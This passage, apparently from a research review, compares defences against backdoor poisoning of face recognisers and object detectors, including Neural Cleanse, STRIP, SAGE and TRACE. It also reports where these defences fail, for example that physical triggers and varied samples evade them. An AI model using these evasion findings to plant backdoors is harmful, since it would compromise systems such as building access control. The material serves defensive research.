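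The success rates in the table are percentages measured on synthetic test pictures. The rates before distillation are ranges because Yang and colleagues don't state which injection rate they used for the defence tests.

| Samples and trigger | Anomaly index, clean model | Anomaly index, backdoored model | Attack success before distillation | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, tennis ball | 1.52 | 1.68 | 77–80 | 62.40 |
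| Edited, book | 1.57 | 1.60 | 76–77 | 39.86 |
| Generated, tennis ball | 1.06 | 4.46 | 88–90 | 77.87 |
| Generated, book | 1.31 | 2.19 | 97–98 | 89.70 |

Neural Cleanse missed both models trained on edited pictures, which scored almost the same as clean models. It flagged both models trained on generated pictures, though the score of the model with the book trigger only just crossed the threshold of 2. STRIP could not separate triggered inputs from clean ones for either kind of sample, and the backdoors still worked after Fine-Pruning had removed hundreds of filters.

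Neural Cleanse doesn't examine the training pictures, so its result for generated pictures doesn't mean that it identified them as synthetic. Yang and colleagues suggest that the generated triggers were easier to find because they were larger. This seems inconsistent with how the method works, since it searches for unusually small patches. Among photographed triggers, it also did best on the small dot stickers and missed the bandana every time. Another possible explanation is that the generated pictures produced stronger backdoors, with higher success rates on synthetic test pictures, so a small patch may have been enough to activate them. The test can't separate these explanations because it gives only one score for each combination.

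Distillation did more against the backdoors from edited pictures, lowering their success rate by about 36 percentage points for the book but only 14 to 18 for the tennis ball. One backdoor still worked 62% of the time afterwards. The tests after distillation used synthetic pictures, so they don't show what would happen with a real ball.

The two tables do not show which kind of sample is harder to detect, because the studies also used different models. Wenger and colleagues tested the defences only on collected samples, in face recognisers whose last layers they had retrained, while Yang and colleagues tested only synthetic samples, in models that recognised pets and household objects. A matched test would keep the object, the number of samples and the network the same, and change only how the attacker made the pictures. Wenger and colleagues had most of what this requires, because they had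 also trained models on pasted sunglasses and bandanas, but they report defence results only for the photographed ones.

### Traces of editing and generation

Digital production can leave traces unrelated to what the picture shows. Pasting can leave a seam, and resizing and blending can leave regular patterns in the frequency spectrum, which describes how much coarse and fine detail an image contains. Image generators can leave their own statistical patterns, and an edited file may lack the camera model, time and exposure that a phone records. A photograph of someone wearing the real sunglasses needs none of this processing, so a defence based on such traces would mainly catch synthetic samples.

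The traces are not unique to poisoned pictures. In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues used the image-shrinking trick from the lane-detection attack to hide a small drawn trigger in pictures of traffic signs. The frequency spectra of the altered pictures showed irregularities absent from the originals. But halving the size of an untouched picture produced similar irregularities, and shrinking it to the model's input size produced stronger ones.

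After the software shrank the images, the spectrum no longer distinguished altered images from unaltered ones, even though the trigger was now visible. The method had detected the technique used to hide the trigger, not the drawn trigger itself. Training sets contain many resized images, so a filter that rejected every irregular spectrum would also reject much of the clean data. Reif and colleagues show example spectra but give no error rate.

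Detectors of AI-generated images are a more direct test of origin. Huang (2026), in *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, reports that trained detectors generalise poorly to unfamiliar kinds of data, while training-free ones are less accurate. Huang's method slightly alters an image and measures how much a network's internal representation of it changes. On one benchmark, this improved the standard score for separating real from generated images by 5.14% over the best trained detector and 39.61% over the best training-free one.

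An attacker who knows a detector's parameters can make it much less accurate. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025), a detector trained on the output of one image generator was 99.79% accurate on ordinary test pictures. Small pixel changes calculated from the detector's parameters lowered its accuracy to between 45% and 51%, about the level of guessing. Most of the errors were generated pictures that the detector missed, since the published precision and recall imply that about 93% of them passed as natural.

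These experiments measured how well a detector separates real pictures from generated ones, which is not the same as finding poison in a training set. An edited sample is mostly a real photograph, so a detector of wholly generated images may miss it. Plenty of synthetic training data is also legitimate. In the bait dataset of Yang and colleagues, the clean pictures were apparently generated too, so a perfect detector would flag every picture without identifying the poisoned ones. The same would happen with the training data of a robot that learns in a simulator.

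Missing camera data is weak evidence for a similar reason, since websites often strip it from legitimate uploads and anyone can add false data to a file. A signed record that the camera creates when it takes a photograph would be harder to fake. But a real photograph of a stranger in the attacker's sunglasses could have a valid record and still be labelled with the wrong name. Such records would push attackers from editing towards photography, and none of the experiments above measured how well the records would screen a training set.

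A defender can check whether a picture matches its label without knowing whether the picture was physically collected or synthetic. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) describes several scores for filtering the data behind text-to-image models. One measures how well a caption fits its picture, and another compares the picture with one that a model generates from the caption. For the face recogniser, the defender could similarly compare each new picture with a verified photograph of the named employee. This should catch dirty-label samples whether the attacker took the pictures or edited them, but it would pass clean-label ones.

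### When almost every alarm is false

Poison is rare in a large dataset, so even a low false-alarm rate can bury the real catches. Take a million training pictures, of which 500 are poisoned, and a filter that catches 40% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of the clean pictures:

$$0.40\times 500=200 \qquad\qquad 0.05\times 999{,}500=49{,}975$$

The filter flags 50,175 pictures, and about one in 250 is poisoned. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 139 hours. Deleting them all without review would remove a twentieth of the clean data and leave 300 poisoned pictures. For half the flagged pictures to be poisoned at the same detection rate, the filter could wrongly flag only 0.02% of the clean pictures.

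Review helps only if the reviewer can recognise a poisoned sample, and subtle changes to correctly labelled pictures are hard to see. In a 2023 study, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of such changes.

An imperfect filter raises the number of samples an attacker has to plant. If it catches a share *d* of them, the attacker must submit *m*/(1 − *d*) for *m* to get through. With a filter that catches 40%, an attacker who needs 30 photographs to get through must submit 50, which is little deterrent. At 99.9%, the attacker must submit 30,000. *AI Integrity* (2026) does the same calculation for text, starting from the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues. A filter that catches 99.9% of them raises the number of poisoned tokens the attacker must submit from about 287,000 to 287 million.

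Submitting 30,000 samples so that 30 get past the filter favours synthetic ones, because editing 30,000 images takes far less labour than taking 30,000 photographs. The approach also depends on the defender deleting flagged samples without investigating them. In practice, 29,970 flagged pictures of people in identical sunglasses would reveal both the attack and its trigger.

### Cleaning from a few verified pictures

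Many defences require a set of pictures, often a hundred or a thousand, that someone has verified as clean, and a mistake in that set can make the defence fail. In earlier tests of one detector, a single poisoned picture among the 100 verified ones made its results worse than random selection.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a much smaller set that deliberately includes confirmed poison. In their main tests it holds 22 pictures, with two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate dataset measures how similar each remaining picture is to these 22, and the method takes a weighted vote:

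$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between picture *i* and verified picture *j*, *g*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for poison and 0 for a clean picture, and τ sets how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes any picture that scores 0.5 or more. A picture equally similar to all 22 verified pictures would score 2/22, or 0.09, so to be removed, a picture has to resemble the confirmed poison much more than it resembles the clean examples.

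The first tests used triggerless attacks meant to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures in a training set of 50,000. It removed between 769 and 995 pictures in all, so it wrongly flagged about 0.5–1% of the clean ones. At the same rates, it would catch about 490 poisoned pictures in the million-picture example above and raise between 5,500 and 10,200 false alarms. That is a large improvement, though more than nine in ten alarms would still be false.

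Backdoors were harder to remove. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label attacks that each poisoned a tenth of one class, or 1% of the whole set. These are the attack success rates, in percent, after cleaning and retraining:

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91 | 13 | 4 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90 | 27 | 89 |
| Wicked-Blended | 94 | 46 | 94 |
| Wicked-SIG | 94 | 34 | 94 |

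Activation Clustering worked better than SAGE against Narcissus but had almost no effect on the other three attacks. Poisoned pictures were a clear minority of the class here, so a high injection rate can't be the only reason Activation Clustering fails. Another defence, FLARE, reduced all four attack success rates to 10% or less, but the resulting models were only 46–55% accurate on clean pictures, while SAGE kept accuracy above 92%.

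Choosing clean examples evenly from every class mattered more than having many of them. In one comparison, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 pictures with a balanced set of clean examples, and 1,500 to 2,200 with a random set.

All these attacks changed pictures digitally rather than using a real object. SAGE depends on poisoned pictures resembling one another, and Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make them more varied. Photographs of different people in different rooms already vary, as do generative edits that draw a new ball each time. The same cut-out pasted into many pictures should be easier to find. If the trigger is an ordinary object, though, the defender may not need a similarity score. After confirming that two pictures of people in the same sunglasses are mislabelled, the defender can search the dataset for the sunglasses.

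Other defences change the training process and don't need samples verified as poisoned. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, which sets aside the samples that the model fits unusually well early in training and makes the model unlearn them later. It relies on a simple trigger often being easier to learn than a face or an animal. It may work less well when the trigger object is hard to learn, such as the phone that Dao and colleagues photographed, because the model might not fit those poisoned samples unusually well early on.

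### Checks on finished models and live cameras

A customer who buys a finished model may have no training data to clean. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, propose that a consumer-protection authority pose as a customer and order a model for a task it specifies. The authority trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models for the same task, then checks whether the delivered model behaves like the clean ones.

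The backdoors in this study were whole categories of natural pictures, such as an unrelated kind of animal, added to one class with a false label. Among models with ordinary training, comparing answers on the task's normal test pictures correctly classified about 93% of the models on both main datasets. K-Arm, which searches for small triggers much as Neural Cleanse does, was right for 68% on one dataset and no better than guessing on the other. This supports the view that a search for small patterns fails against natural content. However, the comparison requires the clean dataset and the full training recipe, so it can expose a dishonest trainer but not poison in data the customer supplied.

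Object detectors have fewer defences. Dunnett and colleagues knew of no backdoor-removal method made for detectors that worked across different designs. They retrained their own backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean pictures of traffic signs, but in most cases the disappearance attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time. The test was hard because the attacker had controlled the training as well as the data.

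The alternative is to check each picture while the detector is running. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) introduces TRACE, which needs only the detector's outputs. It blends the camera's picture with many different backgrounds and measures the detector's confidence in each object. Confidence in a real person or dog varies with the background, while confidence in a trigger hardly changes. To find triggers that make objects vanish, TRACE alters small areas of the picture in turn and checks whether any detections become unstable.

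Detection confidence also stays steady for some clean objects, such as stop signs, because they look much the same everywhere. TRACE compares such objects with a reference picture of their class to avoid flagging them. Its evaluation covered 63 backdoored models, and most of the attacks used digitally inserted triggers. According to the supplementary material, performance dropped considerably when the trigger was two natural objects appearing together.

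Repeated checking also takes time. The version of STRIP that the TRACE study adapted for detectors makes 100 altered copies of each picture. For a car camera recording 30 frames a second, the detector would have to run 3,000 times a second. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* also lists added delay among TRACE's limitations.

Run-time checks that search for digital traces have a more basic problem, which is that a physical trigger may leave none. One rival method looks for unusual high-frequency detail, which a pasted patch can add to an image file. Real sunglasses on a person's face don't add this detail, even if every poisoned training sample had it.

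### Teaching the model the right answer

Defenders can also make synthetic samples. Bi and colleagues suggest, but don't test, adding radar heatmaps that contain the metal reflector and have the correct gesture label, and using a diffusion model to produce them for many positions and angles.

The training loss shows why it might work. Suppose the training set has *m* poisoned pictures with sunglasses and the defender adds *k* more with correct names. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it minimises its loss by giving the attacker's label a probability of

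$$\frac{m}{m+k}$$

The correct name becomes the more likely output once *k* exceeds *m*. Against 30 poisoned photographs, a few dozen correctly labelled ones could be enough. The calculation is only a guide, because a network may learn that certain employees wear sunglasses without learning to ignore sunglasses on a stranger.

Correctly labelled lookalikes reduced accidental activations in the tests with bandanas and heated signs, but those researchers knew which lookalikes to include. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) criticises an earlier defence, DeepSweep, for relying on a known trigger, calling this "hardly a practical assumption". Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger from the model and then train the model to ignore it. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes one,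 MESA, that still requires the trigger's position, its approximate size and the label it produces. A company could instead add correctly labelled pictures of its staff in many common accessories. That would cover sunglasses and scarves, but probably not a particular pattern of stickers.

A defence that uses synthetic pictures also has to work on real objects, and traces of editing can prevent that. If the attacker planted photographs of real sunglasses and the company added pictures with pasted ones, the model could use the pasted edges to tell them apart. It would then learn to ignore pasted sunglasses but still open the door to anyone wearing a real pair. Correctly labelled photographs of employees in real sunglasses would remove that cue, and a company can take a few dozen in an afternoon.
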